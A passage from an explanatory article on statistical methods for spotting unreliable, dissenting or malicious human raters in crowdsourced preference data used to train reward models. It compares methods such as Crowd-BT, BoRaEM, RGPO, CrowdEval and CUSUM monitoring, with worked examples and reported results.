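| Which of two events came first? | 76 | 93.9% | 94.4% | 5 |
| Is a document relevant? (first dataset) | 68 | 74.3% | 80.5% | 2 |
| Is a document relevant? (second dataset) | 386 | 64.2% | 67.8% | 10 |
| Is a tweet positive or negative? | 66 | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1 |

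Accuracy rose by an average of 9.8% across all six methods, a relative gain equivalent to between six and seven percentage points. Much of this came from one method, KOS, which improved by 30%. KOS works best when every rater judges the same number of items, which wasn't true of these datasets. On the sentence task, it was right less than half the time until Jagabathula and colleagues removed ten raters, while a plain majority vote reached 92% without removing anyone. Without KOS, the average gain was 5.8%. Majority voting improved by 3.7%.

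Even those gains are probably optimistic. The reported results use whichever number of removals, from one to ten, turned out best for each method and dataset. Choosing that number requires the right answers, which a company collecting preference labels doesn't have. A reviewer of the 2014 paper raised this problem, and the authors acknowledged in their reply, published with the NIPS reviews, that deciding how many raters to remove is one of the challenges. The 2017 paper gives a rough idea of what happens without hindsight. Across the different numbers of removals, the hard penalty matched or improved on the unfiltered accuracy in 70% of cases and reduced it in the other 30%.

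Many of the raters Jagabathula and colleagues removed were clearly poor, giving nearly every item the same label or answers unrelated to the right ones. Others were accurate on one kind of item and inaccurate on the other. The paper suggests that these raters may have had a different view of a subjective question. In the tweet data, four of the removed raters fitted this pattern, while one almost always gave the same label and one gave answers unrelated to the truth. Of the tasks here, judging the mood of a tweet is the most like judging a chatbot's answers, so it's a little worrying that possible dissenters turned up more often than spammers, though six people are too few to conclude much from.

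A simulation in the same paper comes closer to measuring false flags, because the researchers knew which raters were honest. Each simulated pool had 100 raters, about 30 of whom either answered at random or always gave the same answer. The algorithms removed ten raters. Jagabathula and colleagues counted a removal as correct if the rater was one of those 30 or an honest rater who had been right less than 85% of the time. Even on this generous definition, the share of removals that were mistakes ranged from 6%, in a test with random answers, to 30%, in a test with fixed answers. None of the simulated honest raters had a minority taste, so these figures don't measure how often the algorithms would remove dissenters, which other researchers have measured.

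Removing malicious raters can also waste useful information. In a 2014 simulation by Jagabathula and colleagues, malicious raters always gave the wrong answer and tended to judge more items than others. Removing 15 of the 100 raters cut the number of wrong answers by 16% under majority voting, but raised it by 49% under the iterative procedure that estimates each rater's accuracy and nearly doubled it under KOS. The last two methods can detect that a rater is always wrong and reverse the labels, so the malicious raters had been improving their results. Methods that estimate each rater's reliability together with the rewards can use negative reliability in the same way.

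### Letting a manager break the tie

If attackers can look honest because a method uses only labels, an obvious remedy is to give the method more information. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016), the project manager personally rates a small random sample of the items. The method then works even if most raters are malicious and collude with full knowledge of how the honest raters behave.

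The setting differs slightly from preference labelling because raters score single items from 0 to 1, and the aim is to find the best ones, such as the top half of a set of responses. Each rater sees only a few items, so two raters will usually have none in common and the method can't compare them directly. It estimates which items each rater would have put in the top half if they had rated everything, by fitting a small number of shared patterns to the scattered ratings.

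Reliable raters roughly agree on the order of the items, so their ratings should show the same pattern. If reliable raters make up at least 40% of the pool, at most two separate groups can be that large. The manager's ratings show which group to trust. The manager rates last so that attackers can't adjust their answers to match.

The manager's ratings are essential when reliable raters are in the minority. Attackers could copy the reliable raters' scores onto different items, forming a second group that agrees internally just as well as the reliable one. Without the manager's ratings, the two groups would be indistinguishable. The manager also picks items at random after the raters have finished, so raters can't spot the test items and behave well only on those, as they might with gold questions.

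Suppose a share α of the raters is reliable, the manager wants the best share β of the items, and ε is the tolerated loss in average quality. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones. Leaving out constant factors, the work required is

ratings per rater: 1/(βα³ε⁴)

ratings by the manager: log(1/(αβε))/(βε²)

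If there are about as many items as raters, neither number grows with the size of the pool, so a manager with a million raters doesn't need to do more rating than one with a thousand.

Each rater has to do far more work than the manager, however. With 40% of raters reliable, the top half of the items as the target and a tolerance of 0.1, the manager rates roughly 800 items and each rater rates about 300,000. At 1,000 a week, that would take a rater six years. Halving the tolerance would multiply the raters' work by 16. These figures leave out constants that could raise or lower them a lot, and Steinhardt and colleagues say the requirement for raters is probably higher than it needs to be. They find it "tempting to hope" for a formula that would give about 230 items per rater in this example, but they haven't proved it. They show that the number of items the manager rates is close to the minimum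 whenever α is no larger than β.

The method no longer needs an honest majority, but reliable raters must still make their errors independently and roughly share the manager's ranking. If they don't, Steinhardt and colleagues write, "it is not clear that they should even be called reliable!" Because the method judges raters by their agreement with the manager rather than with the majority, a manager who likes short answers could lead it to follow a 40% minority with the same taste and discard the sincere ratings of the other 60%.

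## Estimating each rater's reliability together with the rewards

With penalty scores, a company evaluates raters before fitting a reward model. It can instead give each rater a reliability parameter in the Bradley-Terry model and estimate the reliabilities and the rewards together from the same votes. A rater's estimated reliability then falls only slightly if they pick the lower-reward response when the two rewards are close, but falls a lot if they repeatedly pick responses with clearly lower rewards.

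### Two formulas for an unreliable rater

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model known as Crowd-BT. Write g for the reward gap between responses A and B, and σ(g) for the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A. Crowd-BT then says

P(A preferred to B) = η σ(g) + (1 − η) σ(−g)

The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability η, and otherwise chooses as if the two rewards were swapped. A rater with η = 1 always follows the model, one with η = 0.5 is equally likely to choose either response, and one with η = 0 always chooses as if the rewards were swapped.

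The reliability parameter β that Shejole and colleagues use, which runs from 1 for an ideal rater to −1 for an adversarial one, belongs to the Boltzmann formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(βg)

The two formulas can agree on hard comparisons but differ a lot on easy ones. The table gives the chance of choosing the better response for two mediocre raters, one described by each formula.

| Reward gap | Ideal rater | Crowd-BT, η = 0.765 | Boltzmann, β = 0.5 |
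|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 74% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 76% | 95% |

The Crowd-BT rater's accuracy never gets much above 76%, however obvious the answer is, as expected from someone who reads carefully about half the time and otherwise clicks at random. The Boltzmann rater always reads, and so gets the easy comparisons right despite having poor judgment. Crowd-BT therefore seems to be the better model of a part-time spammer, while the Boltzmann formula better fits someone who doesn't know the subject well.

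### How BoRaEM works

Shejole and colleagues fit the Boltzmann formula with an algorithm called BoRaEM (August 2026), which works much like the iterative procedure for the one-coin model. BoRaEM starts every rater at a reliability of 0.8, so its first estimate of the rewards treats all raters alike. It then alternates between updating the reliabilities with the rewards fixed and updating the rewards with the reliabilities fixed, until the fit to the votes stops improving.

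To update a rater, take each comparison the rater made and let d be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. If the rater chose the response with the lower reward, d is negative. The new reliability is

β = Σd / (2 Σκd²)

The weight κ comes from Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which replaces the logistic curve with a quadratic whose maximum has an exact formula. κ is 1/4 when the model gives both options equal probability and shrinks as the probabilities become more unequal.

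Suppose a rater made ten comparisons, each with a reward gap of 1, and chose the higher reward eight times. Then Σd is 8 − 2 = 6. At the starting reliability of 0.8, κ is about 0.237, and the formula gives 6 / (2 × 10 × 0.237) = 1.26. The new reliability changes κ, so further rounds give 1.36, then 1.38, and the value settles at 1.39 if the rewards stay fixed. At 1.39, the model predicts that the rater will choose the higher reward 80% of the time, which matches the observed eight out of ten.

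| Higher reward chosen | Σd | Reliability from the formula | Reliability with BoRaEM's default prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 6 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 10 | −6 | −1.39 | −0.90 |

The last column includes a term that Shejole and colleagues add to the formula to pull every reliability towards zero. The term matters most for raters with few votes. Without it, a rater who made two comparisons and chose the higher reward both times would get an infinite reliability. For a rater who chose the higher reward in 80 of 100 comparisons, it lowers the reliability only from 1.39 to 1.31.

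The reward update solves a set of linear equations in which each vote is weighted by the rater's reliability. Votes from a rater with zero reliability have no effect, and votes from a rater with negative reliability count for the response the rater rejected. Suppose two raters with a reliability of 1 choose A, while two raters at −1 and one at 0 choose B. B gets three of the five votes, but the update treats the result as four votes for A and none for B.

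The votes can't determine the scale of the rewards, because the predictions depend only on the reliability multiplied by the gap. A reliability of 1.39 and a gap of 1 predict the same choices as a reliability of 0.69 and a gap of 2. After every round, BoRaEM therefore shifts the rewards so that they average zero, divides them by their root mean square so that their typical size is 1, and multiplies the reliabilities by the same number. If the root mean square in the example were 0.5, this would double the gap from 1 to 2 and halve the reliability from 1.39 to 0.69. A rater's reliability is thus only meaningful relative to those of other raters in the same dataset.

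Rescaling doesn't determine the sign. Reversing every reward and every reliability would fit the votes equally well, a symmetry the one-coin model also has. Starting every rater at 0.8 amounts to assuming that the majority is right.

Shejole and colleagues prove that no round worsens the fit, although the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best. They also prove that each update of the rater and reward estimates comes close to the best available, but under conditions that real data hardly meets. One condition requires all rewards to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so close together that even an ideal rater would choose the better of two items at most 55% of the time. Another requires the number of comparisons to grow with the number of raters times the number of items. In the larger of their two real datasets, that product is about 37 million, but there are only 250,249 comparisons.

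### What a negative reliability does to a dissenter

Reversing votes recovers information from a saboteur who always lies, but it can also reverse the votes of an honest dissenter. The rater who liked short answers matched the majority on only one of eight pairs. If all eight reward gaps were 1, the formula would give this rater a reliability of −1.95 and the careful rater, who matched on seven, +1.95. The dissenter's seven votes for shorter answers would then count as seven votes for longer ones. This is worse for dissenters than a penalty algorithm that removes them, because their own votes push the model further from what they want.

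The effect is larger when many people share the minority taste. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer the longer response and 40 always prefer the shorter one. Plain Bradley-Terry correctly estimates that a randomly chosen rater prefers the longer response 60% of the time. In BoRaEM, the first estimate of the rewards favors longer responses because all raters start with equal reliability. The 40 then get negative reliabilities, so their votes are counted as preferences for the longer response, and the final rewards are the same as if all 100 raters preferred longer responses. The negative reliabilities still record the disagreement, and a company could use them to predict what those 40 people would choose. But a language model trained on the rewards alone would learn that longer is better for everyone. Models that give subgroups their own rewards or reliabilities try to avoid this.

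*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova et al., 2019) points out that people with minority preferences are neither spammers nor malicious, and that the Bradley-Terry model allows for them by treating each choice as partly random. This works when every rater is sometimes in the minority. But if the same raters are in the minority every time, a model with a reliability parameter for each rater will wrongly estimate them to be unreliable.

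Reversal also does little against a careful attacker. Suppose a rater makes 100 comparisons, each with a reward gap of 1, and would honestly choose the higher reward 80% of the time, but flips his votes on the ten comparisons about a topic he wants to influence. He now chooses the higher reward 74 times, and his reliability falls from 1.39 to 1.05. His ten false votes still count about three-quarters as much as an honest rater's, because the formula gives each rater a single reliability, which here depends mostly on his 90 honest votes.

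Some methods rule out reversal. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes BBQ, in which a rater chooses normally with probability q and otherwise picks at random. This is Crowd-BT with η restricted to at least 0.5. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the gap by a reliability, as BoRaEM does, but requires the reliability to be positive. Under either method, a persistent dissenter's weight falls towards zero but cannot become negative, so these methods cannot extract information from a saboteur's votes by reversing them.

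Discounting people who disagree is reasonable for the tasks Xie and colleagues have in mind. In one of their examples, couriers judge how hard a delivery route is, and they attribute disagreement to differences in expertise, explicitly not to taste. That explanation is less plausible when two people disagree over how long a chatbot's answer should be.

### Tests on faces and reading passages

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two real datasets. In the first, 4,091 people saw pairs drawn from 9,150 faces and said which face looked older. In the second, 624 people saw pairs drawn from 472 passages and said which passage was harder to read. The researchers compared each method's ranking with the actual ages of the people pictured or with standard reading levels. Their main measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs the ranking puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong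 order.

| Method | Face ages: rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Reading difficulty: rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.5754 | 79.0% | 0.3407 | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | 0.5787 | 79.2% | 0.3779 | 70.0% |
| BoRaEM | 0.5795 | 79.2% | 0.3698 | 69.6% |

On faces, BoRaEM beats plain Bradley-Terry by one pair in 500. The gain is probably small because the data collectors had already removed raters who failed gold questions about faces with large age gaps. On reading difficulty, estimating reliability helps more, and the older Crowd-BT does best. BoRaEM's clearest advantage over the other reliability methods is speed. It took about 7 seconds on the faces, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT and 83 for HBTL. HBTL is an earlier method that uses the Boltzmann formula, and it scored 0.5793.

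The researchers then added simulated spammers, up to 44.4% of all raters. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, some reversed their answers, and a final test mixed the three types equally. On faces, BoRaEM and two similar methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley-Terry's ranking got much worse. If 44.4% of raters reverse every answer, for example, their votes cancel most of the honest ones and leave a margin of about 11 votes in 100. A method that can flip those answers back can use nearly all the votes.

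These tests don't include cases where attackers are a majority and the ranking could flip. The simulated attackers also reverse every answer, which is the easiest kind of sabotage to detect. Both tasks have objective answers, so a rater who keeps choosing the younger face is wrong, whatever the motive. The results therefore don't show how often the method would reverse the votes of someone with unusual taste.

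In another experiment, Shejole and colleagues simulated raters whose true reliabilities were spread evenly between −1 and 1. BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT all did well, and plain Bradley-Terry did badly. But the average reliability in such a pool is close to zero, so the votes contain almost no information about which of the two mirror-image rankings is correct. The results show that these methods can recover the order of the items, but it's less clear that they can determine which end is the top without outside information.

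### Raters who favour one side of the screen

Crowd-BT gives a rater who always clicks on the left an η near 0.5, since such a rater is right about half the time. Bugakova and colleagues object that a rater may click left only when tired or confused, and a single number near 0.5 also discards much of that rater's careful work. In their alternative, FactorBT, a rater chooses by the reward gap with some probability and otherwise reacts to a listed feature that should not matter, such as position on the screen. FactorBT estimates how strongly each rater reacts to each feature.

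Bugakova and colleagues tested it on the same reading-difficulty comparisons and added spammers who always chose the first passage, up to one for every real rater. Only FactorBT stayed stable. Shejole and colleagues, however, count Crowd-BT among the methods that withstand spammers on that data. They also contradict themselves about FactorBT, listing it once with the robust methods and once with those that "suffer heavily". The evidence on which model works best against this type of spammer is therefore mixed.

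A second test used Yandex's own data. Raters compared the first page of Google's search results with the fifth page of Yandex's, so Google should have won easily. The pages didn't name the search engine, but some raters could guess it from the design, and people working on Yandex's labelling platform tended to favour Yandex. When the researchers added spammers who always clicked left, only FactorBT and plain Bradley-Terry kept Google ahead at every level of spam. In a related test with two kinds of spammer, Crowd-BT looked steadier than FactorBT, a result that Bugakova and colleagues say needs further study.

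FactorBT depends on someone deciding in advance which features are irrelevant. That decision is easy for screen position. But if a company also classed response length as irrelevant, the model would treat a rater's sincere preference for short answers as a bias to correct.

### Too few votes

Each rater adds a reliability to estimate, and with few votes that estimate is mostly noise. With ten comparisons at a reward gap of 1 and no prior in the formula, a rater who votes at random has an 11% chance of an estimated reliability of at least 1.39 or at most −1.39. An ideal rater has a 10% chance of an estimate of zero or below. The face dataset has about 61 comparisons per rater, and the reading dataset has about 19.

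Xie and colleagues prove that estimating a separate reliability for each rater gives more precise scores than treating all raters alike, provided that raters differ and the model is correct. The proof applies as the number of votes grows without limit. With small datasets, treating raters alike can work better. When Shejole and colleagues simulated 500 raters of varying reliability with no saboteurs among them, plain Bradley-Terry did better than BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT when each rater made only a handful of comparisons.

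Aczel and colleagues found something similar in comparisons of AI systems. They repeatedly resampled the raters in each dataset and checked how often each method's top system matched that of a reference ranking. On HUMAINE, which has over 100,000 human comparisons of chatbots, BBQ matched the public leaderboard's winner 98.5% of the time, and a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that doesn't estimate rater reliability matched it 97.4% of the time. Crowd-BT matched it only 82.7% of the time, so using it was worse than ignoring reliability.

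Modelling reliability helped much more on a dataset of compressed images. Among raters who had not passed checks of their eyesight and screen, BBQ found the right winner 61% of the time, Crowd-BT 32% and the Bayesian model 24%. Among those who had passed, all three were right at least 97% of the time, so screening the raters helped more than any of the formulas. Aczel and Theis disclose that they worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of rater evaluation and paid for the image study.

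All these datasets have an advantage over ordinary preference data because the same items appear repeatedly. Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons, so the algorithm could estimate its reward mostly from other people's votes and then check a given rater against that estimate. If a chatbot response appears in only one comparison, with one rater, its reward depends entirely on that person's vote, so the rater always seems to be right. Comparing raters through a reward model would avoid this problem, but Shejole and colleagues leave that for future work.

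### From reliability scores to a trained chatbot

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026) uses rater reliability in training a language model. Its method, RGPO, needs several raters per comparison but doesn't need any response to appear twice. It estimates a confusion matrix, or table of error rates, for each rater and allows three answers: A is better, B is better, or a tie.

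The idea goes back to Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. A table for one imaginary rater might look like this.

| True preference | Rater says A | Rater says tie | Rater says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Tie | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
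| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

This rater often says "tie" when one response is better, which a single reliability number would not show. Suppose two raters have this table, and one votes for A while the other votes for a tie. If the three answers were equally likely beforehand, the combined evidence is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for A, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for a tie and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for B. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 50%, 39% and 11%.

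RGPO estimates these probabilities and the raters' tables by the same kind of iteration as in the one-coin model. It then takes the most probable answer as the label and drops the comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie. If a rater's table shows that they usually say B when the answer is A, RGPO reverses their votes at this stage, as BoRaEM does.

Each rater also gets a reliability score, the average of the three numbers on the table's diagonal, which is 0.6 for the imaginary rater. RGPO uses these scores to weight each comparison in training. It ignores votes for a tie and measures how far the remaining raters agree, counting raters with higher scores more heavily. Under the published formula, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one a weight of 0.5. With three votes against one, the weight is 0.59 if all four raters are equally reliable and 0.68 if the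 dissenter scores 0.4 and the others 0.7. Because the score can't be negative, a low score at this stage reduces the effect of the dissenter's vote but doesn't reverse it.

The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, with four votes on each comparison. The version of HelpSteer2 that includes disagreements has 11,824 comparisons. The researchers added RGPO to DPO and two related training methods, SimPO and IPO. The baselines used the same methods but counted every rater's vote equally. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after correcting for length. The first figure in each pair is the baseline and the second is with RGPO.

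| Dataset | Training method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 30.3% | 49.1% |
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 50.8% → 52.0% |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 73.1% → 80.1% |
| MultiPref | IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 54.6% → 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.8% → 31.8% | 44.3% → 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.6% → 40.3% | 31.0% → 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.7% → 38.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% |

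RGPO improved the score in every pair in the table. It raised 32 of 36 scores and lowered the other four by about a point or less when two more measures are included: the win rate without the length correction and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. On HelpSteer2, all three Qwen models trained with RGPO still scored below the untrained one on the table's measure, so RGPO only reduced the harm from training in those cases.

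It's doubtful that much of this improvement comes from knowing which raters to trust. HelpSteer2 has no rater IDs, so the researchers treated all the labels listed first as one rater's, all those listed second as another's, and so on up to six. They argue that these six positions show different scoring habits, but a position doesn't correspond to a particular person, so improvements on this dataset can hardly come from identifying careless people.

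A simpler explanation is that RGPO drops many disputed comparisons. The share labelled as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, that leaves about 19% fewer comparisons to train on, which almost exactly matches the share of training time RGPO saved. RGPO also beat a filter that removed labels raters had marked as unsure or as guesses. But that filter removed only 4% of labels, so the test doesn't show how well it would work to drop the comparisons with the most evenly split votes.

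When the researchers removed only the reliability estimates, Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref fell to 35.8%, about where it started. When they removed only the weighting, it scored 37.5%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the labels and dropping the ties. Changing one constant in the weighting formula moved the score between 36.1% and 39.1%, a range slightly wider than the gain from RGPO.

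Using the reliability scores to decide whom to exclude would also be risky. On MultiPref they averaged 0.646, with most raters between 0.5 and 0.8 and a few below 0.4. The researchers found that these few scored low mainly because they had labelled very little. A company that banned everyone below 0.4 would therefore mostly exclude people on whom it had little data.

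## Following the same rater over many rounds

Crowd-BT, BoRaEM and RGPO all treat a rater's reliability as constant throughout the dataset. But people who label for months may improve, get tired or switch between honest and adversarial labeling, so a company can also score each rater round by round and look for changes.

### An experiment with staged sabotage

In *CrowdEval*, Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues (2018) tried this on answers from 267 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers judged whether web addresses led to reliable news sites, in 25 rounds of 20 two-choice questions, with up to ten workers per question. From round 13, about half the workers were malicious and the majority answers became much less accurate.

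The researchers arranged this by guiding about 20% of the workers to be malicious in the first 12 rounds and about 50% in the last 13. The record is therefore useful for testing whether a method detects a sudden change, but it doesn't show how consistently workers behave without such guidance.

The tested method, CrowdEval, combines gold questions with peer evaluation, which treats the majority's answer as correct when the right one is unknown. After each round, it scores every worker against the known answers and the majority answers together. It then labels each worker reliable or malicious, depending on which group's past accuracy the score fits better. The larger the estimated share of malicious workers, the more gold questions it adds to the next round.

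The gold questions are needed because peer evaluation can penalise accurate workers when the majority is wrong. If p is a worker's true accuracy, g the share of gold questions and e the chance that the majority is wrong, the paper's formula for the worker's expected score simplifies to

score = p + (1 − g) × e × (1 − 2p)

Suppose a worker is right 90% of the time and the majority is wrong on 30% of questions. Without gold questions, the worker's expected score is 66%. If 70% of the questions are gold, it rises to 83%. If the majority is wrong half the time and there are no gold questions, every worker's expected score is 50%, however accurate they are.

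Scoring workers against the majority answer makes the pool look more accurate than it is. If four of ten workers answer a question correctly and the other six agree on a wrong answer, the six are counted as correct, so the estimated average accuracy is 60% instead of 40%. CrowdEval adds extra gold questions to correct for this.

Qiu and colleagues calculated that the best share of gold questions was zero in the first 12 rounds and about 70% afterwards, and CrowdEval stayed fairly close to that. CrowdEval's error in estimating workers' accuracy was 59% lower than with a fixed 30% share of gold questions and no peer evaluation, and at least 81% lower than with the other three methods they tried. One of those three, which set each worker's share of gold questions according to that worker's last score, took six or seven rounds to detect the change. The researchers attribute this delay to out-of-date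 scores for workers who came and went.

CrowdEval reacts faster because it tracks the whole pool, but that only helps when many workers change together. If one of 267 workers turned malicious, the estimate would barely change. CrowdEval would also be expensive for preference data, because the company would already know the answers to 70% of the comparisons it pays for. And it has only two categories, so an honest dissenter with a low score would count as malicious.

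### How steady raters are when left alone

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence on natural changes. The study followed Mechanical Turk workers on three image-labelling tasks for three to nine months. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 batches of a task.

| Task | Average accuracy at the start | Average accuracy at the end |
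|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

A worker's accuracy rose or fell by about three percentage points on average. Among workers who wrote at least 200 batches of questions, accuracy on their first five batches predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points. Assuming that everyone had average accuracy gave an error of 6.9 points.

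These workers are a select group. On the checking task, only 177 of 3,913 people completed 100 batches, and those who quit earlier may have been less steady. Workers can also put in less effort without becoming less accurate. About 7% of those who described images drifted into writing the same generic phrases about almost every picture, and their accuracy didn't suffer because the phrases were true.

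Workers' accuracy looks much less stable in a dataset from the Chinese company NetEase. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents six million time-stamped labels that 2,413 workers produced over about six months. The workers answered three-choice questions, such as which of several gestures differs most from the others. A worker's accuracy on one batch sometimes differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. However, the batches tested different skills, so these figures mix changes over time with changes of task.

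The two findings are compatible if people perform consistently on one simple task but are much better at some tasks than others. Preference labelling probably resembles the NetEase data more, since a rater may judge a poem and then code. This is a reason to score raters separately on each type of prompt, although each score then depends on fewer labels.

### Ways to keep a running score

Suppose a rater gets 180 of 200 test questions right and then only 30 of the next 50. The lifetime score is 210 out of 250, or 84%, which still looks respectable even though the score for the last 50 answers is 60%.

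| Running score | After 200 answers | After 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime average | 90% | 84% |
| Last 100 answers | 90% | 75% |
| Last 50 answers | 90% | 60% |
| Fading average, 2% weight on each new answer | 90% | 71% |

The table assumes the mistakes are evenly spread within each stretch. The fading average multiplies the old score by 0.98 after each answer and adds 0.02 if the answer was right. Older answers therefore count for less and less, instead of dropping out all at once as they do with a recent window.

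Scoring a rater on fewer recent answers reveals a change sooner but makes the score noisier. If a rater's accuracy stays at 75%, the score for the last 50 answers will usually fall between about 63% and 87%. A lifetime average over 250 answers will usually be within about five points of 75%.

A cumulative test, often called CUSUM, can detect a change without a fixed window length. To detect a fall from 90% to 60% accuracy, it adds 1.39 to a running total for each wrong answer and subtracts 0.41 for each right one, keeping the total at or above zero. These numbers come from comparing how likely each answer is at the two accuracy levels. At 90% accuracy the total tends to fall back to zero, while at 60% it rises by about 0.31 per answer. If the alarm is set at 7, the test would typically catch the rater in the example within about 25 answers of the change. A rater who stays at 90% would give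 at least 1,000 answers, on average, before a false alarm.

But the same test would eventually flag an honest rater whose accuracy had always been 75%, because at that level the total slowly rises. The company needs to compare each rater with their own normal accuracy. This is also fairer to steady dissenters, since a test for change is unlikely to flag someone who agrees with the majority 30% of the time in every round. But it would probably miss a spammer who has clicked at random since the first day.

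Researchers have also built statistical models of how a rater's accuracy changes over time. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, report that their model tracks a rater's true accuracy "quite well" without gold questions. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, use a rater's past behaviour to predict the quality of the next label, and their method can reject predictions that are too uncertain. *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a simpler model that updates each rater's score after every item.

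The NetEase data gives an idea of how much such models can gain. For two workers with over 50,000 labels each, the correlation between accuracy on nearby batches was a little above 0.3, so one bad batch is a weak sign that the next will be equally bad. With a correlation of exactly 0.3, a worker who averages 80% but scores 60% on one batch would be expected to score about 74% on the next.

### False flags from repeated tests

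Suppose a company tests raters on 20 questions per round and flags anyone who gets 12 or fewer right. An honest rater who is right 75% of the time has about a 10% chance of failing any one round. If the rounds are independent, the chance of failing at least once in 25 rounds is

1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 93%

So a rule that bans people after one failure would eventually ban almost every rater at this level. Even in the first round, most flags would be wrong if spammers were rare. In a pool of 95 such raters and five spammers who answer at random, the company would flag about ten honest raters and four spammers.

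Two changes to the rule help a great deal.

| Rule | Honest rater flagged within 25 rounds | Random clicker flagged within 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer right, once | 93% | nearly 100% |
| 12 or fewer right, two rounds in a row | 20% | 98% |
| 8 or fewer right, once | 2% | 77% |

The strictest standard of proof catches only a quarter of random clickers in any one round, but over 25 rounds it catches practically all of them. A company with a long record can wait, unless it expects a malicious rater to do serious damage in the meantime.

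A sound cutoff must account for how many tests each rater will take, how often honest raters get those particular questions wrong, mistakes in the reference answers, and ordinary accidents. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes that genuine annotators can fail attention checks, which are simple gold questions, for innocuous reasons.

To test the effect of a strict cutoff, Hata and colleagues scored workers on their last 30 attention checks and rejected work from anyone below a cutoff of either 96% or 70%. The 96% cutoff allowed only one mistake. A worker with 95.5% accuracy, the median in a pilot study, would fall below it about 39% of the time.

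When workers could see their scores, 200 of the 267 subject to a 96% cutoff stopped working once they fell below it. With a 70% cutoff, almost everyone carried on after falling below it, and their scores often recovered to above 96%. Average accuracy was 95.2% under the strict rule and 93.6% under the lenient one, but the cutoff had no significant effect on accuracy, so the strict rule mainly drove people away. The study also had a useful safeguard, which was to accept any batch in which a low-scoring worker got every attention check right.

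### Patterns in the order of clicks

A company can also look for spammers by checking the sequence of each rater's answers, without knowing which answers are right. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (Ba, Mancenido and colleagues, 2024) calculates how often a rater repeats or switches answers from one question to the next. It compares these rates with those of three kinds of spam: always giving the same answer, alternating between two answers, and guessing at random.

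Each test used a cutoff, set with simulated raters, that flagged 5% of honest people. With around 80 answers per rater, the tests missed 0.4% of spammers who repeated one answer, 5% of those who alternated and 82% of those who guessed. Even with 2,000 answers per rater, the tests missed 44% of the guessers.

Ba and colleagues then applied the tests to people who judged whether two photographs showed the same face.

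| Group | People | Flagged | Flagged people with below-average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 160 | 29 | 22 |
| Prolific workers | 138 | 10 | 5 |
| Airport security officers | 152 | 13 | 4 |

The researchers think the airport officers were unlikely to be spammers. Three tests that each flag 5% of honest people can together flag up to 15%, which would be about 21 of the Prolific workers and 23 of the officers. False flags could therefore account for everyone flagged in those two groups. The Mechanical Turk results are more convincing because three-quarters of those flagged were less accurate than average. The researchers recommend checking speed and accuracy before excluding anyone.

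On preference data, this kind of test is fairly unlikely to flag raters who disagree with the majority. If the company shuffles which response appears on the left, a rater who always prefers the shorter response will click left and right in no particular order, like everyone else. But the test will also miss a spammer who guesses and a malicious rater who reads the responses and picks the worse one, because their clicks will show no order either.

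### Reasons a score can change

A change in a rater's score can have several causes, which would probably leave different patterns.

| Cause | Who changes | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | New raters | Gradual improvement that levels off |
| Fatigue | One rater | A decline during a session, with recovery after a break |
| New instructions | Everyone who receives them | A jump on the same date |
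| Distress | Raters who see similar material | A gradual shift, mostly on emotional topics |
| Shared or sold account | One account | A sudden jump, perhaps with different speed or working hours |
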